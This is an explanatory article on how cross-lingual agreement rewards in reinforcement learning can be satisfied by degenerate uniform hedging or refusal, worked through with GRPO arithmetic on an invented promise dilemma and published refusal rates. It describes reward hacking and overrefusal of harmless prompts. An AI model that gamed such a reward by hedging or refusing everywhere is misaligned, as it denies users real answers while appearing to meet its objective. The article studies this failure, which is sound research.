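# Uniform hedging and refusal as degenerate ways to satisfy cross-lingual consistency objectives

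## Asking a model the same moral or legal question in several languages

Cross-lingual consistency means giving equivalent answers to the same question asked in different languages. Large language models often fall short of it on moral questions. Developers can train for it with an agreement reward, a training signal that rises when a model's answers match across languages or repeated samples, whether or not they are correct. But a model that replies "it depends" to every question in every language is perfectly consistent, and so is a model that always declines to answer. Engineers call such behaviour a degenerate solution because it satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

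The example used throughout is invented. Daniel has promised a friend that he will help her move house on Saturday morning. On the way he meets a stranger whose car has broken down on an empty road, waits with him for the tow truck, and misses the move. A user asks one model whether it was wrong of Daniel to break his promise, ten times each in English, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. The model answers "permissible" eight times each in English and Spanish but twice each in Arabic and Hindi, and answers "wrong" the rest of the time. Over all forty answers, the split is even.

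A verdict is an answer that takes a side, such as "permissible" or "wrong" in Daniel's case, or "liable" in a legal one. A hedge addresses the question without taking a side, as in "people see promises differently, and much depends on the circumstances". Some hedges are good answers, especially conditional ones, which state what facts would settle the matter and how. A refusal declines to address the question. A model has collapsed if it gives the same answer, or the same kind of answer, whatever the question. Giving the same hedge about Daniel in all four languages is not enough to show collapse. The user also has to ask about other cases, such as a man who breaks the same promise because he would rather watch television, or a landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason. If the model answers "it depends" there too, it has probably collapsed.

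### How far verdicts diverge by language

Language models can change their moral verdicts with the language of the question. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated two English collections of moral scenarios and one Chinese collection into the other languages, asked each model to reason step by step in the target language, and recorded its decision. On the English collections, a model's English verdicts differed from its Spanish verdicts on 18% of items, from its Russian verdicts on 20%, and from its Chinese verdicts on 21%. Its Arabic and Hindi verdicts differed from the English ones more often.

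In one printed case, a woman explains that she has stopped exercising with her trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The model judged this explanation reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but rejected it in Arabic on the ground that the trainer could no longer train effectively. In Hindi, the model produced no readable verdict.

The fourth collection, UniMoral, contains no translations. Its scenarios and human judgments come from speakers of each language separately, so the scores measure how well a model matches local annotators. Farid and colleagues report an average F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation errors cannot explain this large gap, but it does not show the model contradicting itself either, since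 the questions differ from language to language. The Hindi score may not reflect moral judgment, because a model that always picked the same option would score 0.33 on a two-way choice where each option is right half the time. Unreadable outputs could also lower the score.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, investigated the source of such differences. A model might judge a Chinese dilemma more leniently than its English original because of how it processes the Chinese story or because it writes its reasoning in Chinese. Ordinary tests change both languages at once, so the researchers tested all four combinations of English or Chinese story with English or Chinese reasoning. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine of their 13 models completed all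 four conditions.

The language of the reasoning mattered about twice as much as the language of the story. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved a model's rate of harsh verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, against 3.5 points for changing the story language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. These averages understate how many individual answers change, because a verdict that turns harsh cancels one that turns lenient in the overall rate. The share of individual verdicts that flipped ranged from 16.2% for GLM-4.6 to 36.5% for Ernie-4.5, using the collection on which each model did worse.

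This result needs several qualifications. The researchers controlled the language in which a model wrote out its reasoning, which may not reveal the computation behind it, and some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models that complied well, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell to about 1.6. The Chinese reasoning was also roughly a quarter as long as the English, so less deliberation may account for part of the effect. Translation seems a less likely explanation, because a rerun with Google Translate gave much the same pattern. The researchers also took only one answer per condition, with randomness switched off, so a model that favors one verdict 55 to 45 in English and the opposite verdict 55 to 45 in Chinese can look as divided as a model that always gives opposite verdicts in the two languages.

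Both studies provide little evidence about hedging because of their methods. Farid and colleagues mostly used prompts that required a choice between two options, though some allowed "uncertain" as a third. Li and colleagues excluded refusals, technical failures and any other answer that was not one of the two verdicts, which removed 85 of the 847 Reddit dilemmas in the condition with the most exclusions. The results therefore mainly show how verdicts vary when a model gives one. A related finding on personal advice also comes from forced choices. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers eight models and 12 languages, the advice moved away from confronting the other person when models generated their answers in the user's language instead of English.

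### Why agreement appeals to people without an answer key

To repair the split over Daniel, a developer would usually need a list of questions with correct answers, but for contested moral questions nobody has a list that everyone accepts. Even if annotators are willing to write one, someone has to pay for it again in every language. Checking whether the model's answers agree costs much less, because it requires only the question, its translations and a way to compare the answers.

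Consistency across languages can be a useful training signal in mathematics. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) trained models on 1,000 English school-mathematics questions without using the answers. The model translated each question into the other languages, solved every version, and was rewarded when its final answers matched. Accuracy rose in most languages. In mathematics, though, a correct final answer is the same number in every language, and a program can compare numbers without interpreting them.

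The case for agreement rests on logic that *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) sets out for any test with a fixed set of possible answers. If two experts disagree on a question, an observer who doesn't know the subject can still tell that at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, the observer learns nothing about whether they are right, because they may share a mistake. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), applied the reasoning about disagreement to test models in chess, forecasting and legal prediction (whether a case involves a human rights violation, whether to grant bail). It found logical contradictions in all three, and each contradiction revealed an error without the need for an answer key. The legal tests looked for contradictions in general, and there is less evidence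 on how legal verdicts change with the language of the question than there is for the moral judgments discussed above.

In Daniel's case, the model usually says the act was permissible when asked in English or Spanish, and wrong when asked in Arabic or Hindi. The developer therefore knows that the model's usual answer is incorrect in two of the four languages, even without knowing whether the act was permissible.

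Disagreement between languages proves an error only if the question has one correct answer that is the same in every language. Legal questions can easily fail this condition. A question in Spanish about a landlord's liability that doesn't name a country might concern Spain or Mexico, and a model that answers differently in English may simply have assumed a different legal system. Naming the jurisdiction in the question fixes this. Moral questions are harder to fix, because people disagree about whether a single answer exists. Someone who thinks the weight of a promise depends on the customs of those who made it could accept both verdicts on Daniel if the language of the question were a fair sign of where he lives. Often it isn't, because English and Spanish are each spoken in many societies. Li and colleagues treat consistency as a safety requirement in some settings and local adaptation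 as the better aim in others.

Even where the condition holds, training for agreement differs from testing for it. A developer who tests for agreement can treat each disagreement as a warning of a possible error. Training the disagreements away removes that warning without showing that the answers are correct. Training could move the English and Spanish answers to "wrong", the Arabic and Hindi answers to "permissible", or all four to a hedge, and the agreement score would be equally good in each case.

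### How training on agreement works

A language model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt can yield "permissible" on one run and "wrong" on the next. Drawing several answers to the same prompt is called sampling, and the share of each answer among the samples estimates how likely the model is to give it. Elhady and colleagues drew 32 samples per question in each language.

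In reinforcement learning, a program gives each sampled answer a numerical reward. Over many questions, an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Training can only strengthen answers the model already produces at least occasionally, because nobody shows it an ideal answer. It will also strengthen whatever earns reward, even if the designer didn't intend it.

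Elhady and colleagues used a common version of this called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its distinguishing feature is that it compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. *LANG* (2026), another paper on multilingual reasoning, gives the standard formula. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

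where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose the developer gives one point to each of the ten Hindi answers about Daniel that matches the usual English answer. (An agreement reward can use other targets, such as the pooled answers of all languages.) The two "permissible" answers receive 1 and the eight "wrong" answers receive 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each "permissible" has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each "wrong" has an advantage of (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. Training therefore pushes the Hindi answers strongly towards "permissible". Once all ten say "permissible", every reward equals the mean, every numerator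 is zero, and this group no longer pushes the model in any direction. The same would be true if all ten received 0, because GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group, however good or bad the answers are.

### Replying in the user's language is a separate goal

The phrase "language consistency" usually refers to keeping a model's output in one language, rather than to agreement between its answers in different languages. Models trained on mathematics and programming tend to mix languages as they reason, and a user who writes in French may get a chain of reasoning with English and Chinese words in it. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports this problem and addresses it with a reward bonus of 0.1 when the parts of the output are all in the same language. LANG gives no reward, even for a correct answer, unless the reasoning and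 the answer are both in the language of the question. The effects of such rules on performance vary. Mistral reports that performance held up, while *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) records a drop in accuracy, especially in languages with little training data, and *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) finds that enforcing the rule markedly weakens reasoning across languages.

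A reward of this kind does not depend on what the answer says. The model that calls Daniel's act permissible in English and wrong in Hindi earns it in full, as long as the Hindi reply is in Hindi. An agreement reward measures only whether the answers match, so a model that answered all four users in English could earn it in full. Some projects use both as separate rewards. *Think Natively* (2025), for instance, has one reward for staying in the input language and another for bringing the reasoning in other languages into line with the English reasoning.

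On moral questions, rewarding a model for reasoning in the user's language may conflict with rewarding it for agreement across languages. Li and colleagues found that verdicts changed more with the language of the reasoning than with the language of the story. If that carries over from prompting to training, the first reward could widen the differences that the second is meant to reduce.

Cross-lingual consistency has more than one definition. Elhady and colleagues require the same final answer to equivalent problems, after a program converts the answers to a common form. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, compare whole distributions of responses to translated prompts, so a model that is split 80 to 20 between two answers in English should be split about 80 to 20 in Hindi as well. Numerical answers are easy to convert to a common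 form. For the question about Daniel, somebody has to decide which free-text replies count as the same answer. If the categories are "permissible", "wrong" and "it depends", a model that hedges in all four languages counts as consistent.

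## Why the same hedge or refusal everywhere earns full agreement

An agreement reward uses a formula to score a set of answers. Under the two formulas below, a model earns the maximum by giving the same answer in every language, whatever that answer is. Elhady and colleagues devised one of the formulas and tested it only on questions with checkable answers, leaving other tasks to future work. For moral questions like Daniel's, the evidence is mostly arithmetic. The calculations about him use invented shares and don't come from a published source.

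### Two formulas with the same maximum

Suppose a model answers one question many times in each of $L$ languages, and let $p_l(a)$ be the share of its answers in language $l$ that equal $a$. Averaging over the languages gives the pooled answer distribution, which is the share of each answer among all the samples together:

$$q(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l(a)$$

Mean pairwise agreement gives each answer $a$ a reward of $q(a)$, the fraction of the pool that matches it. The average reward is $\sum_a q(a)^2$, which is also the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool match. EMPO, a method listed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), uses a single-language relative of this reward. It sorts a model's answers into clusters by meaning and rewards each answer by the fraction of samples in its cluster.

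Elhady and colleagues pay the logarithm of the same share:

$$r(a) = \log q(a)$$

The average reward is then $\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$, the negative of the pool's entropy (a measure of how widely the answers are spread). The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller share is negative, so the highest possible average is 0.

Constant answers maximize both mean pairwise agreement and the mean log-share reward. For any share $q$ between 0 and 1, $q^2$ is at most $q$ and $q \log q$ is at most 0 (taking $0 \log 0$ as 0), with equality only when $q$ is 0 or 1. Since the shares add up to 1, mean pairwise agreement cannot exceed 1 and the mean log-share reward cannot exceed 0. Both reach these limits only when every answer in the pool is the same, regardless of which answer it is.

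| How the model answers about Daniel | Mean pairwise agreement | Mean log-share reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" 80% of the time in two languages and 20% in the other two, otherwise "wrong" | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| "Permissible" 80% of the time in all four languages, otherwise "wrong" | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| Always "permissible" | 1 | 0 |
| Always "wrong" | 1 | 0 |
| Always "it depends" | 1 | 0 |
| Always a refusal | 1 | 0 |

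Liu and colleagues compare whole distributions of responses, and by their measure the model in the second row would already be perfectly consistent. It still earns less than the maximum reward, so these rewards push the model towards certainty as well as agreement.

Both formulas score one question at a time, so neither penalizes a model for giving the same answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows an example from single-language training, in which a small model answered 0 to unrelated science problems and received full reward for agreeing with itself.

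### When the hedge earns more than either verdict

All constant answers score the same, so where training starts determines which one it reaches. An answer earns more reward the more common it already is, so one that is more common than the others early on tends to spread.

Suppose the model now also hedges about Daniel. In English and Spanish it answers "permissible" 50% of the time, answers "wrong" 10% of the time, and hedges 40% of the time. In Arabic and Hindi the percentages for the two verdicts are swapped, and it still hedges 40% of the time. The pool contains 30% "permissible", 30% "wrong" and 40% hedges, so a hedge earns the most in every language, even though one verdict is more common than the hedge within each language. Under the log-share formula (with natural logarithms), a hedge earns −0.92 and either verdict earns −1.20. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.22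 for a hedge and −0.82 for a verdict, so the next update makes "permissible" less likely in English, where it is the model's most frequent answer.

If the model hedges only 20% of the time, the result reverses. Suppose it answers "permissible" 70% of the time and "wrong" 10% of the time in English and Spanish, and the reverse in Arabic and Hindi. The pool is then 40% "permissible", 40% "wrong" and 20% hedges, so each verdict has an advantage of +0.5 and the hedge has an advantage of −2.

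He and colleagues analyze how such a lead develops over many updates in a model that answers a single question in one language and earns a reward for matching its own most frequent answer. They prove that the model converges on whichever answer was most frequent at the start, as long as that answer keeps its lead and every update increases its share. They also give a formula for an idealized update. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / penalty strength) and rescales the results to add up to 1, though real updates make only part of this change.

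When that formula is applied to the pooled reward with a penalty strength of 1, each update multiplies an answer's probability by its pooled share, because the exponential of a log-share is the share itself. If hedging starts at 40%, it rises to 47%, 61%, 83% and 98% in four updates. If it starts at 20%, it falls to 11%, 3% and then almost nothing, but the languages still disagree. English settles at about 88% "permissible" and Arabic at about 88% "wrong", because the pool remains evenly split and both verdicts get the same reward. In practice, random variation among the samples would probably give one verdict a small lead, which would then grow.

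The dividing line between the two cases is easy to find. Let $h$ be the pooled share of hedges, and let $s$ be the more common verdict's share of everything else. That verdict holds $s(1-h)$ of the pool, so the hedge earns more when

$$h > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With evenly split verdicts, $s$ is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. If one verdict holds 80% of the non-hedged answers, the threshold rises to about 0.44, and with only one verdict it reaches one half. Training therefore favors hedges most easily where languages disagree, which is also where a developer has the most reason to train for agreement. More possible verdicts lower the threshold further, so a legal question with three equally common outcomes (liable, partly liable, not liable) has a threshold of one quarter.

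The choice of target also affects whether the hedge is favored. Elhady and colleagues use the pooled distribution by default but also try two alternatives. One rewards each answer according to its share in English, with a floor of 1% to keep the logarithm finite. In the 40% example, this would favor "permissible" in every language because it is the most common English answer. The other rewards each answer according to its share in its own language, which would strengthen "permissible" in English and "wrong" in Arabic and so preserve the disagreement. Only the pooled target favors the hedge in this example, but the English target would too if the hedge were the most common English answer.

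A developer might instead compare each answer only with answers in the other languages. A hedge still gets the most agreement when 40% of answers are hedges. An English "permissible" matches 23% of the Spanish, Arabic and Hindi answers, "wrong" matches 37%, and a hedge matches 40%.

Elhady and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes likely continuations even more frequent, and they report that higher temperatures sometimes made training unstable. If each answer were a single choice, this temperature would shift the pool only slightly, from 30/30/40 to about 32/32/36, and the hedge would still be the most common answer.

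### How hedging can spread to clear-cut questions

More worryingly, hedging could spread from Daniel's case to clear ones, such as the landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason, even if the model used to call that wrong in every language.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism that could produce this. The theory concerns single-language training in which a model earns reward for matching its own majority answer. In its simplest form, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem $i$ is

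$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

$u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly $v$ affects each one. $u_i$ receives only the $1/N$ share of the training signal that comes from its own problem's samples, while $v$ receives the signal from every problem. Ding's examples of a shared part include a preference for some format, a bias towards short answers, and a favorite number.

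A general readiness to say "it depends" would be another candidate, and it has an advantage over a general readiness to give any one verdict. Training might push towards "permissible" in Daniel's case and "wrong" in the landlord's, and those pushes partly cancel in the shared part, while pushes towards "it depends" add up across all the contested questions.

Under Ding's equations, hedging on contested questions could make a model hedge more on clear ones too. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, a hedge and a verdict, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The model hedges 60% of the time on 600 contested questions and 40% of the time on 400 clear ones. With three samples per question, Ding's formula for the push towards an answer with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. The push towards hedging is therefore +0.048 on a contested question and −0.048 on a clear one, and the average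 across all questions is +0.0096. On a clear question, the push from its own samples has a weight of 1/1,000 and contributes −0.000048. The average push, which arrives through the shared part, has a weight of $\lambda^2$, or 1/100, and contributes +0.000096. The net push is +0.000048, so hedging increases on the clear questions even though the model usually gives a verdict on them.

The value of $\lambda$ here is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.07, the clear questions would at first move towards their verdicts. No one has measured how strongly moral questions are coupled in a large language model.

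### Rewards that only punish contradiction

Some agreement rewards do not require answers to match. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency across related inputs, and describe a general function for scoring it. One of their examples returns 0 if two answers are factually consistent and −1 if they are not.

A refusal makes no claim about Daniel, so it is consistent with every other answer and always earns 0, as does a hedge that takes no side. A verdict loses reward whenever it is compared with the opposite verdict. In the pool with 40% "permissible", 40% "wrong" and 20% hedges, either verdict earns −0.4 on average and the hedge earns 0. The GRPO advantages are then −0.5 for a verdict and +2 for a hedge, the same sizes as under the log-share reward but with opposite signs.

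A refusal that appears in only 1% of samples still earns more than any verdict that another sample contradicts, so there is no one-third threshold here. A uniform verdict can also earn 0, but only after the opposite verdict has disappeared from every language.

Refusals do not have to be uniform to avoid a penalty. A model that answers "permissible" in English and refuses to answer in Arabic never contradicts itself, so it loses no reward. Pres and colleagues' framework also allows a stricter rule that requires equivalent outputs. Under that rule, the mixed behavior loses reward, but refusing in all four languages still earns the maximum.

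Pres and colleagues warn of "degenerate fixed points", states in which a model satisfies the consistency measure but gives unhelpful answers. Their example is a model so conservative that it trivially avoids contradiction. They raise this as a concern about optimization and don't report an experiment that demonstrates it. Their remedy is to combine consistency with other training objectives.

Even a reward that requires matching answers can behave like a contradiction-only reward if the judge is lenient. For free text, the judge is often another language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose the English answer is "it depends on whether his friend had other help" and the Hindi answer is "it depends on how solemnly he promised". A judge that compares only their overall positions would count them as matching. But if the friend had plenty of help and the promise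 was solemn, the English answer suggests Daniel did nothing wrong and the Hindi answer suggests he did.

A stricter judge could also compare the reasons. In the example with 40% hedging, if the hedges cited four different considerations equally often, each version would make up only 10% of the pool, behind the verdicts at 30%. This would reduce the reward for vague hedging, but it would also penalize good conditional answers, which contain more details that can differ. It would barely affect refusals, because "I can't help with that" contains no reasons to compare.

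### Why collapse tends to persist

Once a model hedges in every sample, the agreement reward in GRPO can't move it away from hedging, even if the hedge is completely uninformative. As with the ten matching Hindi verdicts, all the samples earn the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that the advantage formula then gives zero divided by zero, which standard implementations set to zero.

The same rule can also preserve complete disagreement. Suppose every English and Spanish answer is "permissible", every Arabic and Hindi answer is "wrong", and each language's samples form their own group. The pool is split evenly, so every answer receives a reward of −0.69 under the log-share formula. This reward is low, but it is the same for every answer in a group, so GRPO doesn't change the answers in any of the four languages.

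A model that has almost collapsed into hedging still gets a training signal, but the signal usually favors more hedging. If the model gives a verdict with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ samples contains both verdicts and hedges is $1-(1-p)^N-p^N$, a formula that *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for mixtures of success and failure. With one verdict per hundred answers and groups of 32, about 27% of groups are mixed. In a group with one verdict and 31 hedges, the verdict matches almost nothing in the pool and receives an advantage of about −5.6, while each hedge receives about +0.18, so the update makes verdicts even rarer.

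These updates do get weaker as collapse approaches. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when every reward is 0 or 1, the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. That standard deviation is 0.5 when the rewards are evenly split, about 0.17 when one reward in 32 differs from the rest, and 0 when all are the same.

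The way a developer assigns credit for agreement can remove the signal much earlier. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward shared by all members of a group has no effect in GRPO. If a developer computes one agreement score for the ten Hindi answers and gives it to each of them, the model learns nothing from it, even if the answers disagree. Rewarding each answer for its matches with others in the group works, but at less than half the intended weight. With two samples it doesn't work at all, because both answers always get the same reward, whether or not they match. Comparisons with answers in other languages avoid this particular problem when those answers belong to other groups.

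The agreement reward no longer moves a collapsed model, but a reference penalty, if training includes one, could still pull it towards its earlier behavior. *ExTra* (2026) notes that this penalty remains active when the rewards are equal. Elhady and colleagues included such a penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001.

A second reward can also restore the signal if it varies within the group. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) analyzes a reward that combines accuracy with diversity. When all the accuracy scores are equal, differences in the diversity scores still produce nonzero advantages. But ten differently worded hedges about Daniel could satisfy a diversity reward. The second reward can bring back verdicts or conditional answers only if it scores them higher than an empty hedge and the model occasionally produces them.

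Technical fixes for unanimous groups are less promising here. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, most of them designed for tasks with known answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects groups with identical rewards and resamples them. Under an agreement reward, a nearly collapsed model would then train mainly on the mixed groups, where the rare verdicts earn less reward. RL-ZVP derives advantages from the model's uncertainty at each step of the text. This produces an update, but the model's uncertainty about its wording is little indication of whether it should have taken a side.

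Switching to an algorithm without group comparisons, such as REINFORCE, would not help either. REINFORCE can weight each answer directly by its reward, so if every hedge earns 1 for matching the majority, a unanimous group makes hedging even more likely. Under the log-share reward, a unanimous pool earns 0 and has no effect on training.

Training on other questions may still change the model's answers about Daniel, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If verdicts are more common than hedges on most of those other questions, the training could shift the model back towards giving verdicts. If hedges are more common on most of them, the training could eliminate the few verdicts that remain.

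## How often models hedge or refuse on contested questions, and when they are right to

When verdicts are evenly split, hedges can become the most common answer once they exceed a third of the total, so a model's hedging rate before agreement training matters a great deal. Published rates of hedging on moral questions range from nearly zero to 100%, partly because researchers asked different questions, allowed different answers and counted different things as hedges.

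### Rates on moral and political questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates of hedging. They let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" instead of choosing between two values. When the models compared values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The models differed more on concrete dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose a side, Gemma-3-4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral on nearly every dilemma.

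When asked to choose between patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models expressed indecision in very few cases, and less often than people did. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which used trolley problems, GPT-4o clearly picked one of two options in 94% of its answers, Llama 2 in 93% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. The remaining answers include both refusals and replies that took no side, which the researchers counted together.

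Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers six models and 1,350 pairs of political prompts, mostly on American topics. Each pair contains the same request from opposing sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often. Refusals were much rarer, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

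A developer can't directly compare these percentages with the one-third threshold. The threshold applies to repeated answers to one question, while the percentages cover many questions, and Mahajan and colleagues switched off randomness when they collected theirs. A model with a 50% hedging rate might hedge half the time on every question, in which case agreement training could push its answers to all of them towards hedging. Or it might always hedge on half the questions and never on the rest, leaving GRPO no verdicts to recover on the first half and no hedges to strengthen on the second. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to sample many answers to each question in each language.

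### Refusals by language

The available comparisons between languages cover refusals but not hedges, and most use harmless requests rather than moral questions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) comes closest to law, testing small models on prompts that look toxic but are harmless. Averaged over five topics, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 17% of the French prompts and 16% of the German ones. Adding a prefix that referred to a supreme court raised these rates to 46% and 52%. The prefix also increased refusals by Gemma 4 E4B, though from a much lower level, while Qwen 3 stayed near zero in both languages. Apertus refused far more often with the prefix in French, but the effect was much smaller in German, where a manual check confirmed that its answers complied. The paper did not test legal verdicts, but its results suggest that mentioning a court can change how often a model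 refuses, by an amount that varies with the language.

The evidence is mixed on whether models refuse harmless prompts more often in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports an average refusal rate of 9.8% for harmless prompts in such languages, though it focuses on how often models answer harmful ones. In *HealMed* (2026), which posed 400 medical questions in each of nine languages, GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Newer models hardly refused at all (GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall). In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern on neutral prompts about social groups, refusing 169 in English and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

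Refusal rates also differ among widely used languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to remove the toxicity from hateful text produced substantially more false refusals in Spanish and consistently few in Chinese. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) tested older models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 7B refused 16% of them in Japanese, 8% in French, 6% in Chinese and 1% in Italian. The researchers suggest that models become more cautious where safety training is limited, but this is hard to reconcile with the same model's refusal of 61% of the English prompts. The rates are also only loosely comparable, because the researchers selected prompts separately in each language and chose ones likely to provoke a refusal.

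In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. The models refused 3.3% of the time overall. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese. Some refusals may be honest, since a few models declined because they didn't recognize the person.

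Such differences matter for agreement training because the reward pools answers across languages. Suppose a model refuses the question about Daniel 90% of the time in Arabic and 5% of the time in English, Spanish and Hindi. Refusals then make up 26% of the pool, and a verdict still earns more than a refusal even if the verdicts are evenly split. If the model also refuses 90% of the time in Hindi, refusals rise to about 48% of the pool, and training will reward refusal in English and Spanish as well.

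### What counts as a hedge or a refusal

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how stable language models are as graders, includes detailed rubrics for hedging and refusal, adapted from Anthropic's political test. The hedging rubric covers opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty, and caveats. One version is a scale from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (hard to find any clear position), and another is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the response is hedged.

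A grader using the yes-or-no version could label a clear verdict as hedged because it contains a caveat. An example is "Daniel did nothing wrong, because the stranger needed help, although he should have called his friend". On the five-point scale, this answer would probably get a 2, or a 3 if it also mentioned that some people put promises first. Anthropic's figures need the same caution because they count responses that acknowledge the other side, so the 46% can include persuasive essays that raise an objection and answer it.

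The upper end of the five-point scale doesn't separate useful hedges from useless ones. An answer that explains exactly when Daniel was wrong and when he wasn't could score as high as "it depends", because it presents competing possibilities and commits to neither.

*Jagged Judges* grades refusals on a scale from doing what the user asked to declining without offering an alternative. It tells the grader to ignore caveats and apologies, so a vague answer about Daniel can count as full compliance. Hedges and refusals seem to overlap little in practice. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded the refusals of 16 models and found no hedging in any of them, so it is reasonable to count the two separately.

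When asked again, the nine grader models in *Jagged Judges* changed their yes-or-no hedging labels 0.1% of the time and their refusal labels 8% of the time. But when a message claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, they reversed 54% of the hedging labels and 69% of the refusal labels. Nine in ten reversed hedging labels changed from "not hedged" to "hedged", while most of the large changes on the five-point scale were toward less hedging. The graders' consistency when asked again therefore doesn't show that they apply a stable definition of hedging, and the study had no correct hedging labels to check them against.

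Simpler methods of detecting refusals make cruder mistakes. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) searched for stock phrases at the start of a response, including "I cannot" and "No." If a model were asked whether Daniel did wrong and answered "No. He stopped to help someone," this method would record a refusal. It could also miss refusals that never use a stock phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, between 22% and 34% of the refusals by Qwen models were implicit. A missing verdict may not be a refusal either. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports anecdotally that many apparent refusals of moral dilemmas were answers in the wrong format.

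### How wording and personas change the rate

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also measured how much the refusal rate depends on the prompt's wording. They gave 16 open-weight models three classification tasks in English. Some prompts left the form of the answer open, some told the model to reply only with a label, and some added that it had to pick one. When rating offensive text, models tended to refuse open prompts more often. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the open prompts and 17% of all prompts, and Gemma2-9B refused 40% and 13%. Since the researchers sampled the three wordings about equally often, nearly all of these two models' refusals must have come from the open prompts. The two Llama 2 models were exceptions, with lower refusal rates on open prompts (61% and 74%) than overall (77% and 87%).

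A forced-choice test can make a model look decisive when it would hedge or refuse in ordinary conversation. The forced answers may also be less informative. Mahajan and colleagues compared how a model ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its forced choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model answer "depends" in the abstract comparisons and dropped those answers. Some of the answers it had been forced to give apparently reflected no stable preference.

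Prompt wording is a problem for cross-lingual training because translation changes it. If the instruction to choose is firmer in the Hindi version of a prompt than in the English one, the model may hedge at different rates in the two languages even if it treats the underlying question the same way.

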